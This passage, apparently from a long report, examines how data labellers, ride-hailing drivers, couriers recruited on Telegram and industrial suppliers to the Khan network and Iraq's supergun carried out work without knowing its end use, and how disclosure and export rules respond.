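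His managers at Appen did not know much more, whereas a foreman at Oak Ridge could work out what the plant was making. A man the reporters call Will, who managed teams of Somali workers, knew that some projects were for military agencies and understood the technical aims, but he did not always know why the client wanted the data. Though he generally thought the work was peaceful, on one project he felt "part of a war somewhere" and could not get further answers. All nine former managers who spoke to the reporters said the company closely guarded the details of its military projects.

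The reporters could not tie any worker's tasks to a particular military contract, and say only that Ismail may have been helping the US military. His memories fit the known contracts loosely at best, because his recordings included news reports and public meetings, while the database contained telephone calls. Appen also sold language data to software companies, and a firm that wanted a Somali voice assistant would have needed much the same transcripts.

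The headline is less careful than the story, and some people who cite it have gone further. Dias states as fact that gig workers in Africa unknowingly aided the US military. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Done Data Work?* that Appen's workers contributed to systems used to watch Palestine and Venezuela. Rivet Joints flew near both places, but the reporters did not show that anything from Appen was on board. They established that Appen sold language data to the military over about fifteen years, that some of it was in Somali, and that workers could not tell which of their tasks, if any, were part of it.

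Appen did not respond to the reporters. The British Ministry of Defence, which has three Rivet Joints, declined to comment on the contracts. Most of the American units that received freedom of information requests did not reply or said they had found no records, and one sent 720 pages, all blacked out.

### Border paths and Pokémon

In late 2016 Krystal Kauffman began labelling satellite and aerial images on Mechanical Turk for a requester called GeoHIVE. She looked for whales, nesting cranes, and tortoises in the Galápagos, and enjoyed the work because she had studied geology. Several years later the task was to mark border crossings, and the examples showed footpaths and single tyre tracks in a desert. She did a few sets, at 25 to 65 cents for ten to fifteen images, and then stopped. She and other workers looked into GeoHIVE and found that it belonged to Maxar Intelligence, which had contracts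 with the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. GeoHIVE's ownership is well established, but the use of the labels is her inference. She suspects they helped to catch migrants, though she accepts that the project may have been a good one.

In 2026 Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, was at the centre of a dispute about players of Pokémon Go, a phone game in which people hunt cartoon creatures in real streets. Players could earn rewards by filming their surroundings. DroneXL (2026) reported in June that Niantic Spatial, a company that had separated from the game's original maker, owned about 30 billion of these scans. Niantic Spatial had used scans from the game to train software that lets a machine find its position by sight when satellite signals fail, and in December 2025 it had announced a partnership with Vantor. DroneXL wrote that Vantor was preparing to put the technology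 into drones and other military robots.

In Guardian Australia's *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones*, Niantic Spatial and Vantor both said that the scans had trained Niantic's foundation models, the general models on which it builds its products. They also said that Vantor had not received the scans and that their partnership was at an early stage. Niantic Spatial said that players had opted in to scanning under the terms of service. The number and ownership of the scans are less certain. The Decoder's *Pokémon Go data helped train AI now linked to military drones* counts millions of scans rather than the billions reported elsewhere, perhaps because one of the figures is for single images. Parreno (2026), in *Niantic Spatial Explains Why They Did Not And Cannot Sell Pokemon Go*, relays a statement that Niantic Spatial has no rights to the game's data.

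The company may never have handed over the data, as it says, and players may still have contributed, because a model's owner can share what the model learned from the scans without sharing the scans themselves. Vantor also has a US Army contract for 3D terrain data worth up to $217 million, but nothing published links the scans to that contract. So far, the players have helped to train a navigation model whose owner has a military partner, but nobody has identified a drone that uses it.

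### Why a client might have good reason not to say

One reason is that the work may be classified, and Kauffman accepts that such work needs secrecy. Even from unclassified labels, an opponent can learn which objects the Pentagon wants its software to find, and so what to hide. Anyone can open an account on a public platform, so if Figure Eight had put the Pentagon's name on the Maven tasks, its Russian users could have read the list of objects.

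The Pentagon could avoid the problem by giving the work to employees with security clearances, whom it can tell the purpose. It already has to do this with classified images. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much other sensitive labelling has moved to cleared workers since Maven, because those records are closed too. The Appen contracts that the Bureau saw end in 2020, which would fit such a move, but Appen might have lost the business, or the reporters might not have seen later contracts. Clearances would not help people who label ordinary pictures that a military supplier later finds useful.

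Commercial clients have secrets as well. A carmaker that posts thousands of photographs of cyclists at dusk shows its rivals what its cars cannot yet recognise. The outsourcing firms between clients and workers also risk losing customers. In February 2026 a Swedish newspaper reported that Meta's camera glasses were capturing intimate footage. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviews a woman who had worked on Meta's systems in Nairobi for one such firm, Sama. She said that Meta's work stopped arriving that night and that her managers began looking for whoever had talked to the press. In April Sama made more than 1,000 people redundant, and the woman said managers had blamed the article. A firm in that position has good reason to keep its clients' names off the tasks. But it could keep the carmaker's name secret and still tell workers that the photographs are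 for driver-assistance software.

A client may also not know the end use. The makers of COCO did not, and Appen built up a catalogue of datasets that it could sell to several kinds of customer. General-purpose AI models have even more possible uses. In May 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Google, eight years after Maven, had agreed to let the US military use its models in classified systems for "any lawful purpose", and that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Someone who corrects a chatbot's grammar for one of these companies may be improving a military system, and the person who writes her instructions may not know it either. Not knowing the end use could excuse much of Appen's silence, but it does not excuse Google's in October 2017, when the company knew which project the labels were for. It does little to excuse NTechLab, which was making face recognition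 and knew who its customers were.

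## What do drivers, couriers and errand-runners not know about the jobs they accept?

A driver for a ride-hailing app such as Uber or Lyft meets her passenger within minutes of accepting a job, whereas a data labeller seldom meets the people who will use her work. The driver mostly lacks information only while she is deciding whether to accept. For years, drivers often learned the destination and the pay only after they had agreed to a trip. Someone who collects a parcel may never learn what is in it or who really wants it.

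### The offer

Drivers typically have fewer than ten seconds to answer an offer, according to *Rideshare Transparency* (2024), which interviewed nine Uber and Lyft drivers, most of them in the north-eastern United States. One recalled getting a request while driving across a bridge at about sixty miles an hour. Another worked in a region where Uber paid a set rate for each mile and minute, but could not do the sums in time.

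The information on the screen varies by place and year. Knittel (2024), in *Using information to curb racial discrimination*, describes the standard Uber screen during a 2018 experiment, and the trade site Ridesharing Driver describes the one in fixed-rate markets. The table compares these screens with Uber's newer one and the minimum Colorado law requires of ride-hailing apps.

| Offer screen | Before the driver accepts | Afterwards |
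|---|---|---|
| Uber's standard screen, 2018 | Map of the passenger's location; passenger's rating | Passenger's name |
| Uber, fixed-rate markets | No destination or trip duration, unless the driver has earned the right to see them | Destination, once she reaches the passenger |
| Uber, "Upfront Fares" | Estimated fare, pickup and drop-off | Tips, waiting fees, changes to the fare |
| Colorado's legal minimum | Pay, direction and distance to the passenger, estimated miles and time, any tip already promised | What the passenger paid and what the driver received |

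Uber has required some drivers to accept most jobs without knowing the trip's duration or direction before it would show them these details. In Australia, it offered this information only to drivers in its three upper tiers who accepted at least 85 per cent of requests. Ridesharing Driver describes the same threshold in fixed-rate markets.

Uber told its Australian drivers that their acceptance rate would not otherwise affect the trips they received. Drivers doubt such assurances. One of the nine had set the app to accept every request automatically, because missing a request while driving lowers the rate, and he or she sometimes drove a long way for very little. A woman who was uneasy about some neighbourhoods late at night said she would not cancel those trips because she feared it would damage her rating. San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System* describes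 a report in which a third of drivers said that offers slowed down when they were close to earning a bonus. Uber denies slowing offers to drivers who turn down cheap rides. Drivers can't check this because they do not know how the software allocates trips.

### Why hide the destination?

Ride-hailing platforms hid destinations from drivers who were deciding whether to accept a trip. According to Borneo Bulletin's *Uber courts drivers by letting them pick rides*, this was meant to get passengers a car promptly and stop drivers from refusing them for going somewhere unpopular. *Ride Acceptance Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers* (2021) calls the practice "blind passenger acceptance" and notes that it can reduce drivers' income. In *More choice on trip requests*, Uber later listed the "inconvenient surprises" the practice had caused, such as long drives to collect someone for a short trip.

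Uber tried both showing and hiding trip details in California within about eighteen months. In *Keeping you in the driver's seat*, it announced that every driver in the state would see the destination, distance and fare of every trip before accepting it. Carolyn Said reported in the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the company was trying to avoid having to reclassify its drivers, whom it treated as independent contractors. Advocates for minorities and people on low incomes told her they feared drivers would refuse trips to places such as East Oakland, which already had poor transport.

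A third of Uber's drivers in California turned down more than 80 per cent of requests, according to company figures reported in Fox Business' *Uber considers ending fare-setting policy for California drivers*. Uber told the *Los Angeles Times* for the column *Uber reneges on the ‘flexibility’ it gave drivers* (2021) that pickup times had risen by 56 per cent. The Markup's *Uber and Lyft Experiment with Labor Practices Amid Driver Shortage* (2021) reports that in the spring of 2021 Uber stopped showing the fare, destination and distance to drivers who did not meet certain conditions. By then voters had passed Proposition 22, the ballot measure that let Uber keep its drivers as contractors. A driver in San Diego told the *Los Angeles Times* columnist that many who had supported the measure felt "completely deceived".

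These figures do not show that drivers avoided poor neighbourhoods. They all come from Uber, which had changed other things at the same time. It had let drivers ask for more than the standard fare, and in *Upcoming changes to the driver app* it blamed that feature and the lack of fixed passenger prices for a 117 per cent rise in rider cancellations. The pandemic also fell in the middle of the period. Drivers who refused four trips in five may have been turning down the badly paid ones.

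Researchers have studied discrimination by passenger identity more directly than discrimination by destination. *Using Information to Curb Racial Discrimination* cites earlier work which found that Uber drivers were twice as likely to cancel on passengers whose names are used mostly by African Americans. Drivers saw the name only after accepting, so the bias appeared as cancellations. For *When Transparency Fails*, researchers varied passengers' names and pictures on a large platform in Washington, D.C., after platforms had removed signs of race and gender from the request. They found no bias in which requests drivers accepted, but once drivers could see the profile, they still cancelled more often on some passengers, depending on race and apparent support for gay rights. When Knittel's experiment put the name on the first screen for some drivers in three cities, there was little sign that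 cancellations rose or fell.

Hiding a fact until after acceptance may therefore only postpone the refusal, and the same could happen with destinations. A driver who learns at the pickup that her passenger wants to go to East Oakland can still cancel, and he has then waited for nothing. But she has already used time and petrol to reach him, so she may be more willing to make the trip than if she had seen the destination before accepting.

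Drivers complain more about money than about where they are sent. *Rideshare Transparency* used a language model to sort about 1.4 million Reddit posts and comments by drivers from 2019 to 2022, and counted 31,340 complaints about missing or misleading information. Of these, 37 per cent were about bonuses, 29 per cent about fares and 11 per cent about routes. Another 3 per cent were about danger, from multitasking at the wheel or from unsafe areas. The proportions are rough, because a check by hand found that the model had mislabelled about one complaint in five, and people who post on Reddit aren't typical drivers.

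### What the apps show now

Uber now mostly tells drivers a trip's destination and pay before they accept it. It introduced Upfront Fares in a few American cities in 2021 and brought them to parts of California in September 2022, regardless of a driver's acceptance rate (*More transparency with Upfront Fares*, 2022). In a March 2025 notice of the same title, Uber said it planned to expand them to more of the country that year. Some American drivers may still have the older screen. In Canada, Uber shows the destination and pay on every request (*More transparency with upfront offers in Canada*). In February 2024, Lyft began giving drivers more information about the earnings on each ride and guaranteeing them a minimum share of what passengers pay, starting in its larger, more urban markets (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026).

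Under Upfront Fares, Uber shows drivers what a trip pays but no longer publishes rates per mile and minute, so they don't know how the software calculated the figure. Uber told drivers that fares would generally rise on short trips and fall on long ones. Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch objected in The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) that nobody could verify a calculation the company kept secret.

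Colorado is one state that requires ride-hailing companies to give drivers information about a job before they accept it, under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-075* (2024). A companion statute covers food delivery and other delivery apps. The state's labour division explains the ride-hailing rules in *Interpretive Notice & Formal Opinion (“INFO”) #23B* (2025). The notice's list of what an offer must contain has no separate entry for the drop-off address, although a footnote on shared rides mentions the last passenger's destination. Under the notice, a company may not suspend drivers, or limit their access to offers or customer support, for turning down offers. In the division's example, an app may no longer reserve faster support for drivers who accept 90 per cent of offers, though it may reserve it for those who complete 100 rides in three months.

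When drivers can see a trip's destination before accepting it, Uber has to rely on a rule to prevent discrimination. Drivers may decline any trip, but not because of the people or businesses in the area. They give no reason when they decline, so only a pattern over many refusals could show that a driver is breaking the rule.

### Lo-Letha Hall

None of this information would have told a driver that the person who ordered the trip was lying. On the morning of 25 March 2024, Lo-Letha Hall, a 61-year-old Uber driver, went to collect a package from a house near South Charleston, Ohio. Scammers had been calling William Brock, the 81-year-old farmer who lived there. According to WOWO's *Scam Call Led to Fatal Ohio Uber Driver Shooting*, which draws on court records, the caller first told him that a relative was in jail and needed bail money, then began to threaten him. The callers wanted $12,000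 in cash. According to Springfield News-Sun's *83-year-old man gets 21 years to life for murder of Uber driver* (2026), they reportedly said that he and his family would die unless Hall called to say she had the money.

Investigators determined that a scammer had sent Hall through the Uber app and that she thought the job was an ordinary delivery, according to My Columbus Magic's *Ohio Man Convicted in Fatal Uber Shooting of Black Woman*. Soon after the shooting, the sheriff's office said that both she and Brock appeared to be victims of scam calls, according to CBS News' *Uber driver shot and killed by 81-year-old Ohio man*. But investigators noted that she knew nothing of the threats Brock had received, My Columbus Power reported after the conviction.

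Brock assumed she was one of the criminals. Her dashcam recorded her walking backwards and shouting for help while he threatened to shoot her in the leg if she did not give him her phone. She was unarmed and tried to leave. He shot her six times, and she died in surgery.

At his trial he said he had feared for his life. In January 2026 the jury took an hour to convict him of murder, felonious assault and kidnapping, WHIO-TV reported. In February the judge gave him a sentence of 21 years to life, and his lawyer said he would appeal. Nobody had caught the scammers by then, and the FBI was still investigating.

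Brock knew that somebody was using threats to extort money, but not that Hall was a driver doing a routine job. Hall did not know about the extortion, who her client was, what the package was for, or that phone calls to Brock were part of the same job. Only the requester knew all of this. More detail on the offer screen would not have helped, because Hall had the address, and a screen that met all of Colorado's requirements could still have described an ordinary pickup. Uber presumably didn't know the purpose either.

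### Easy money on Telegram

The scammers had apparently not planned for Hall to die, but in March 2025 Ukraine's state security service, the SBU, warned that strangers who ask someone to "simply deliver a parcel" to a police station or army recruitment office are trying to kill that person. Observador's *Chantagem com 'nudes'* (2025) reported the warning along with two cases from that month. In Ivano-Frankivsk, two boys of 15 and 17 had answered a job advertisement on the messaging app Telegram and followed instructions for a promised $1,700. According to the SBU, Russian operatives then set off the explosives the boys had made. The older boy died, and the younger was badly hurt and now faces a terrorism charge. In Ternopil, the SBU found a device before it could explode, and said the plan would have killed the 14-year-old girl carrying it. Russian agents had blackmailed her with private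 photographs.

Ukrainian authorities say that Russia has recruited many teenagers through Telegram since its full-scale invasion in 2022. At least 13 minors are serving prison sentences and police have detained more than 300, according to figures from *The Washington Post* in NDTV's *"Easy" Work Trap*. In 2025 the United Nations human rights office reported further credible allegations of such recruitment. Russia denies the allegations and accuses Ukraine of recruiting Russian children. Sorting recruits by what they knew requires care, because the SBU, Ukraine's security service, is a party to the war and often announces cases before a court has heard them, and recruits have good reason to say they did not know what their jobs were for.

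Many of them knew what they were doing, if not always for whom. Maksym Parshyn, 17, took $300 to set fire to railway equipment and said he would not have done it if he hadn't needed the money. A 15-year-old whom the reporters call Vikentii was first told that he would only have to make explosive devices, then learned that he also had to plant one. He left it outside a police station in Kharkiv, where it injured no one. The Kyiv Independent's *Teen recruited by Russia caught while preparing terror attack in Ukraine* (2026) reports the SBU's claim that it caught a teenager planting explosives he had assembled himself. The boys in Ivano-Frankivsk also knew what they were doing, if the SBU is right that they made the explosives, but they had no way of knowing that the plan included their own deaths.

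Yaroslav Suzanskyi was 16 and had about five dollars when he answered an advertisement offering $165 for an "easy" job. The job turned out to be arson, and he did it. The same people then offered him about $1,430 for another errand and left a wired box for him to collect. Ukrainian officers stopped him on the way, and he is serving five years. He says he thought the box blocked radio signals and learned only later that it was a bomb. He may have been mistaken about the box, but he had reason to suspect the errand because he had already committed arson for the same people.

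The case closest to real ignorance came to light in October 2026, when the SBU announced that Russian agents had separately recruited two boys, aged 17 and 16, in the Kyiv region. According to UA.News' *Russia recruited teenagers to carry out sabotage operations in the Kyiv region*, each boy met a fake account posing as a girl in an online chat. Then a man claiming to work for the SBU wrote that the girl was under arrest for treason and that the boy could avoid prosecution by helping the investigation. The older boy set fire to several lorries. He was also supposed to hide a package for the younger one to collect and use to block a road.

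The 17-year-old knew he was burning lorries, but by the SBU's account he believed he was doing it for his own country's security service, so he was wrong about both the client and the purpose. The younger boy would have collected a package that a stranger had left, and would not have needed to know about the fire. The 17-year-old is in custody on an arson charge and faces up to ten years in prison. A court will have to decide whether the deception excuses him.

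Ukraine's deputy justice minister, Yevhen Pikalov, said the young convicts had not acted out of love for Russia: "$500 on Telegram, that's it." He was describing their motive, and most of them probably knew the job was a crime. Unwitting recruits seem to be a minority of those the authorities have named, but they may be harder to count, since someone who innocently delivered a parcel might never learn what happened to it.

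Someone who knows what is in a parcel can still be wrong about its purpose. The Jerusalem Post's *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russian parcel bomb plot* reports the court's finding that the plot's Russian organisers meant the shipments to scout out opportunities for later sabotage. Whatever the convicted man knew, a courier who carried one of these parcels would have been helping to plan another attack.

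### A blank and a cover story

When Uber hides a destination, it already has the address and chooses when to show it. The driver knows that Uber is withholding the destination, and she learns it within half an hour or so. She can complain, as drivers did for years, and a legislature can order the company to disclose destinations. Her loss is usually money, and sometimes her safety.

The scammer had filled in Hall's order, and it looked like any other, with nothing missing. The boys near Kyiv got a story that explained why they had to act, why they had to keep quiet and what would happen if they refused. A worker who questions such a client, whether a person or one of the AI agents that now post errands, only gets more of the story. A disclosure rule cannot easily bring out the truth either, because the platform that carries the message does not know it. The platform could at most check who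 the requester is.

Suzanskyi could see that the advertisement for an "easy" job didn't say what the job was. The SBU advises the public to treat that omission as a warning, and it regularly texts Ukrainians asking them to report strangers who promise easy money for "simple tasks". That advice might have reached Suzanskyi before he set the first fire, but it would have been less useful to a boy who thought he was already talking to the SBU.

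## How did weapons programmes buy from suppliers who did not know the end use?

A state that builds a weapon in secret often has to buy from engineering firms, and it has to import any equipment the country cannot make. Few firms would knowingly equip a bomb factory, and their staff can read a drawing, so they see far more of a job than a courier does. Some firms have nevertheless supplied such programmes without knowing it, because a weapons plant mostly uses ordinary equipment that a dairy or a refinery also needs, such as pumps, valves, pipes, computers and machine tools.

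Governments require export licences mainly for goods on published lists, which cover weapons and things that are especially useful for making them. Most industrial goods are on no list, so a seller who suspects nothing has no reason to apply for a licence. The buyer therefore tries to avoid raising suspicion. It can hide the client by using a front company, which exists to buy on somebody else's behalf, and hide the end use with a cover story. It can also split orders over several suppliers or shipments so that no single order reveals the whole project.

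Managers on the Manhattan Project split their orders for raw materials within the United States. Iraq bought abroad in the 1980s, and its weapons programme drew on more than forty Western companies, according to History Today's *Hidden Assets*. The Wisconsin Project, which tracks the spread of weapons, found in *Licensing Mass Destruction* that front companies for every known nuclear, chemical and missile site in Iraq had bought American computers. To the seller, a small order from one of these companies would have looked like an ordinary office purchase.

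Malaysian detectives who studied the best-documented of these networks concluded that some of its European suppliers probably knew what they were selling, since they had dealt with the same buyer since the 1980s. Others did not know, because the parts resembled those used in oil drilling and water treatment.

### The factory in Shah Alam

The buyer was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had equipped Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant through discreet purchases in Europe and later sold the technology to other countries. In *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, Albright and Rietz estimate that his network had more than fifty key people and list its customers as Libya, Iran and North Korea. Libya wanted centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, whereas Oak Ridge's calutrons had used magnets.

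Some of the parts came from Scomi Precision Engineering, known as SCOPE, a factory at Shah Alam in Malaysia with about thirty permanent staff. It machined metal parts to order, including car parts, and its parent company served the oil industry. Most of what is public about its role comes from the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004). In 2001 B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who was close to Khan, offered SCOPE a contract to make components for the petroleum and gas industry, worth about 13 million ringgit (some $3.4 million at the time). SCOPE made fourteen kinds of component, though a later paragraph of the police report gives twelve, and sent them to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The staff believed the components would stay in Dubai for use in the oil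 and gas business.

Tahir also sent a consultant, the Swiss engineer Urs Tinner, who worked at the factory from April 2002. Tinner installed machines and recommended which aluminium to buy. The aluminium was not a controlled material, so nobody worried about the purchase. Whenever the staff finished a component, he took back the drawing, saying he was protecting trade secrets. He also deleted the drawings from the factory's computer, and the staff thought he was careful.

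On 4 October 2003 Italian authorities searched a German-owned ship, the BBC China, in the port of Taranto and confiscated five containers on their way to Libya. The police inventory lists more than 25,000 aluminium parts of nine kinds, in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. Tinner left the factory that month, taking his computer's hard disk and his own personnel file. Five weeks after the search, officers from the CIA and Britain's MI6 visited the head of Malaysia's Special Branch and asked for help.

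### What should SCOPE have known?

Dawn reported that SCOPE admitted making the parts but said it had not known their final destination and had believed they were for the oil and gas industries. The police agreed. They had shown photographs of the seized parts to specialists at the country's atomic licensing board and its nuclear research institute, who found it difficult to confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. "These parts could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components," the board wrote. If specialists could not identify the parts when they knew they were under suspicion and saw nine kinds together, a machinist who made only one kind could not have known its purpose.

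The firm's name on the boxes is also evidence that it did not know it was supplying a nuclear programme, since it would presumably have left its name off if it had known. This is weaker evidence about the managers than about the packers, because managers who knew might not have told anyone else.

Most of Tinner's strangest behaviour came too late to warn anybody. He took the hard disk and the file in October 2003, two months after the last shipment. Before that, SCOPE had seen a consultant who collected and deleted drawings, a single large order from a businessman whose family firm dealt in computers, and a delivery in August 2002 whose packing list was addressed to one Dubai company, though Tinner had the goods sent to another. A cautious manager might have asked which oil company would use the parts. The police report does not record anyone asking, and at one point it states that Tahir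 and Tinner never declared what the components were for.

There were also reasons to doubt the independence of the police. Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply* (2004) describes SCOPE as a company controlled by the prime minister's son. The prime minister promised an investigation "without fear or favour" and in the same statement called the parts generic. Lim Kit Siang, an opposition leader, called for an all-party inquiry so that people could believe the firm's exoneration. Much of the police account also relies on statements from Tahir and SCOPE's own staff.

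The United States took a harsher view. In January 2009 it imposed sanctions on twelve people and companies that had contributed to the network "materially and with requisite knowledge" (Federal Register, 2009). They included Khan, Tahir and Shah Hakim Shahnazim Zain, the chief executive of SCOPE's parent. Under the statute, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is so, so the finding did not have to show that Zain had been told. The State Department's *Lifting of Sanctions on Person Associated With the A.Q. Khan Nuclear Procurement* (2011) removed him from the list two and a half years later. Albright and Rietz, one of whose institutes had assisted the Swiss prosecutors in a related case, still count SCOPE's directors and employees among the people involved in the network who were never prosecuted. For the employees, at least, this does not mean that they knew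 the end use.

The managers did not report any suspicions they had, and Malaysian law did not require them to. The police found no provision in the country's atomic energy law that covered such components.

An insider ended the scheme. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, credited the interception to "operational daring" that had penetrated the network, according to Arms Control Wonk (2006), a blog on nuclear weapons. The blog also relays the journalist Ron Suskind's account that the CIA had recruited Urs Tinner. Accounts differ on when this happened. Tinner's father Friedrich told a Swiss court in 2012 that he had made the first contact himself, and his answers implied that the family's work for the agency began only in 2003. Press reports had put Urs's recruitment in 2000 or 2001. The family signed a million-dollar contract with a CIA front company on 18 June 2003. According to a Swiss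 parliamentary report quoted by Swissinfo, agents won over Urs's brother Marco three days later. In all of these versions, SCOPE's last shipment left while its consultant's family was working for American intelligence.

The three Tinners pleaded guilty to knowingly helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme until June 2003. Swissinfo's *Tinner family avoids jail* reports that the sons were sentenced to 50 and 41 months, much of which they had already spent in detention. The judges thought the family had cooperated more out of fear and for money than from any wish to stop Khan. David Albright, who has studied the case for years, said in Swissinfo's *Lessons not yet learned in Tinner nuclear case* that they "only stopped because they got caught".

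Tahir told the Malaysian police that another supplier's goods aboard the BBC China escaped the seizure and got through to Libya, and that a further consignment arrived two weeks later. Libya renounced its nuclear programme that December.

### Iraq's petrochemical pipes

SCOPE asked the authorities nothing. In the other case, two British steel firms did ask, and officials told them to go ahead.

In the late 1980s Iraq commissioned a gun larger than any built before, under a scheme called Project Babylon. Its designer was Gerald Bull, an artillery engineer who ran Space Research Corporation in Brussels. Sir Richard Scott, the judge who later led the official inquiry into British exports to Iraq, called the project "an almost unbelievable concept" (*'Unbelievable' project and the SIS failure*, The Independent, 1996). Its implausibility helped Iraq, because someone who sees a steel tube larger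 than any existing gun barrel is unlikely to think it is part of a gun.

In June 1988 Walter Somers, a forge in the West Midlands, asked the Department of Trade and Industry whether it needed a licence to export metal tubes to Space Research Corporation in Belgium. In July Sheffield Forgemasters, a larger steelmaker, asked the same about tubes for Iraq, which it understood to be for making polyethylene, a plastic. In August Walter Somers sent a further inquiry connected with that contract. Polyethylene plants work at very high pressure, so it was reasonable for one to order very strong steel pipe. The department told both firms that they needed no licence. Forgemasters wrote again in August 1989 and waited three months for an answer. These dates come from a ministerial statement in Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament.

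A Security Service note of July 1988, which surfaced only during Scott's inquiry, records that a firm, apparently Walter Somers, had become suspicious of an order for two large steel tubes, partly because Space Research would not say who the customer was or what the tubes were for. The firm reported the approach to defence intelligence. A Ministry of Defence scientist thought the tubes might be pressure vessels or gun barrels.

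The company's local contacts also included Sir Hal Miller, a Conservative MP, who took its worries to the government. He later told the Commons that he had offered officials a choice: Walter Somers could withdraw from the contract, fulfil the order so that they could trace the tubes, or simply carry on. He repeated the offer a year later. It is hard to think what more a supplier could have done except refuse the work, and the authorities would have learned less from a refusal than from tracing the tubes.

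The department was now the only body outside Iraq's own network that had heard from both firms about the same project. It could not use this advantage because it had made no written record of what Miller and a Walter Somers executive had told it. As a result, Scott found, the officials who handled export licences "were not in a position to identify the connection" between the two orders. The Ministry of Defence, the trade department and the Security Service also did not use their existing system for exchanging such information. The Ministry of Defence told Parliament in 1991 that its two telephone calls with Walter Somers had not established that the tubes had a military purpose (Hansard, 1991). Even if that is true, the trade department knew in June 1988 that the order had "possible military implications", according to the extracts in *100 damning criticisms by Scott that MPs must consider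 today* (Blackhurst, Cooper and Hellier, 1996).

MI6 knew about an Iraqi long-range gun by September 1989, and in December it told a wide circle of officials in one line of a weekly digest. The summary that went to ministers gave no hint that British companies were involved. The Independent's *'Muddled' communications that left officials in the dark* (1996) reports that some of the people who issued export licences were at times still waiting for security clearance, so they could not have read a fuller summary. The British government had unintentionally compartmentalised the matter almost as thoroughly as Iraq had.

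### Who stopped the gun?

On 10 April 1990 customs officers at Teesport, in the north-east of England, detained eight steel tubes bound for Iraq. The crates bore the name of an Iraqi petrochemical project. Forgemasters insisted that the order was for a pipeline and that the British authorities had cleared it (Los Angeles Times' *British Firm Denies Making ‘Super Gun’ for Iraq*). Military experts inspected the tubes and concluded that they were parts of a gun. Forty-four other tubes had already been shipped, but ministers said that nobody could complete the gun without these eight.

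The Independent reported at the time that customs officers had become suspicious of the export documents. But forty-four tubes had left the country before officers detained the last eight, so it seems more likely that somebody told customs where to look. Ministers congratulated the officers, which also let the ministers avoid discussing what their own departments had known.

David James, who chaired the company that had owned Walter Somers, claimed that he had supplied the information. Connett (1993), *Factory visit 'led to supergun discovery'*, reports his account to Scott's inquiry. On a routine visit to the forge, James noticed three odd pipes among the many there, one with a muzzle "like a strip-cartoon siege gun". The managing director assured him that they were for a petrochemical plant and that the authorities had cleared them. James made more inquiries, then rang MI6. The officers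 he met were disappointed because they were looking for something much bigger. Israeli intelligence had tipped off European services about a giant gun, and MI6 had been searching for its makers for a year. James then asked his banking contacts and learned that the bigger tubes were at Sheffield Forgemasters.

This is one man's account, given three years later, and he admitted that he had kept his dealings with MI6 from a parliamentary committee. But it fits the government's dating, since ministers told the Lords that the link between the gun and the British contracts became clear only in late March 1990 (Hansard (1992)). If the account is true, a visitor who had no part in the work exposed the order. Walter Somers's managing director correctly believed that the government had cleared the pipes, and he took this as proof that they were harmless.

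Customs had arrested the managing director and a former Space Research employee, among others, and wanted to prosecute. The government's barrister advised that a jury was unlikely to convict them once it heard about the supplier's warnings of 1988. According to The Herald, customs officials twice asked the attorney general to overturn this advice, without success. The charges were withdrawn in November 1990 (Hansard (1992)).

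### Rules for goods that are on no list

The supergun exposed a gap in the law. A few days after the seizure a minister, Lord Strathclyde, told the Lords that the need for a licence "depends on the item and not necessarily on the end user" (Hansard (1990)). On the same day the trade secretary told the Commons that any firm that thought its goods might have a military application must apply for a licence. Walter Somers had already asked about its goods because it thought they might have one, and had learned that it did not need a licence.

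One remedy is the end-use statement, a form in which the buyer declares what the goods are for and who will have them, and usually promises not to pass them on. Officials can check the statement, and prosecutors can try to prove it false. But the buyer fills it in, so Tahir could have written "petroleum and gas, Dubai" as easily as he said it. The same statement would have the same weakness if requesters had to fill it in before posting work online.

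During the 1990s the United States and then the European Union added a rule, often called a catch-all control, for goods not on any control list. Under the current EU regulation, from 2021, an exporter needs a licence for unlisted goods if the authorities tell it that they may be meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An exporter that knows of such a purpose must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The rule would have applied to both firms' tubes in 1988 if the officials who thought they might be gun barrels had told the officials who wrote the letters, and a related provision covers conventional arms for countries under embargo, as Iraq was. It would not have applied to SCOPE's parts unless somebody in Malaysia had known their purpose or been warned.

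Under US export rules, knowledge of a fact includes being aware that it is highly probable. A court or an official may infer this awareness from a firm's deliberate avoidance of the facts, which is the idea behind wilful blindness. The Commerce Department publishes a list of warning signs, or "red flags", and tells exporters that they must look into any they see. A firm that sees none may generally rely on what its customer says.

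| Warning sign | SCOPE | Supergun |
|---|---|---|
| The customer is reluctant to discuss the end use | Tahir named an industry; police record no named final user | Space Research would not tell Walter Somers; Forgemasters was told petrochemicals |
| The goods do not suit the buyer's business | Family firm sold computers; consignee was a trading company | Space Research was best known for artillery, though it did civil work too |
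| Delivery arrangements are odd | One consignment went to a different Dubai firm from the one on the packing list | Nothing obvious: the crates were marked for Iraq |

Forgemasters made the most dangerous parts but had the fewest warning signs. SCOPE had several, though each has an innocent explanation, and contract manufacturers often work for traders whose customers they never meet. Still, under the list, SCOPE would have had to ask a question that apparently nobody asked.

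In February 2004, Malaysian police cleared SCOPE, finding no law against its shipments. Two months later, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to control exports that could help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010. The act has a catch-all clause for goods not on the control list, and in July 2025 the government used it to require notice before anyone exports advanced American AI chips.

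In May 2025 the US Commerce Department also added warning signs for sellers of advanced chips, mainly about buyers who might pass the hardware on to China. That September it extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on its blacklist, and added a warning sign for cases where a seller knows that a customer has a blacklisted owner but not how large the stake is. Two months later it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

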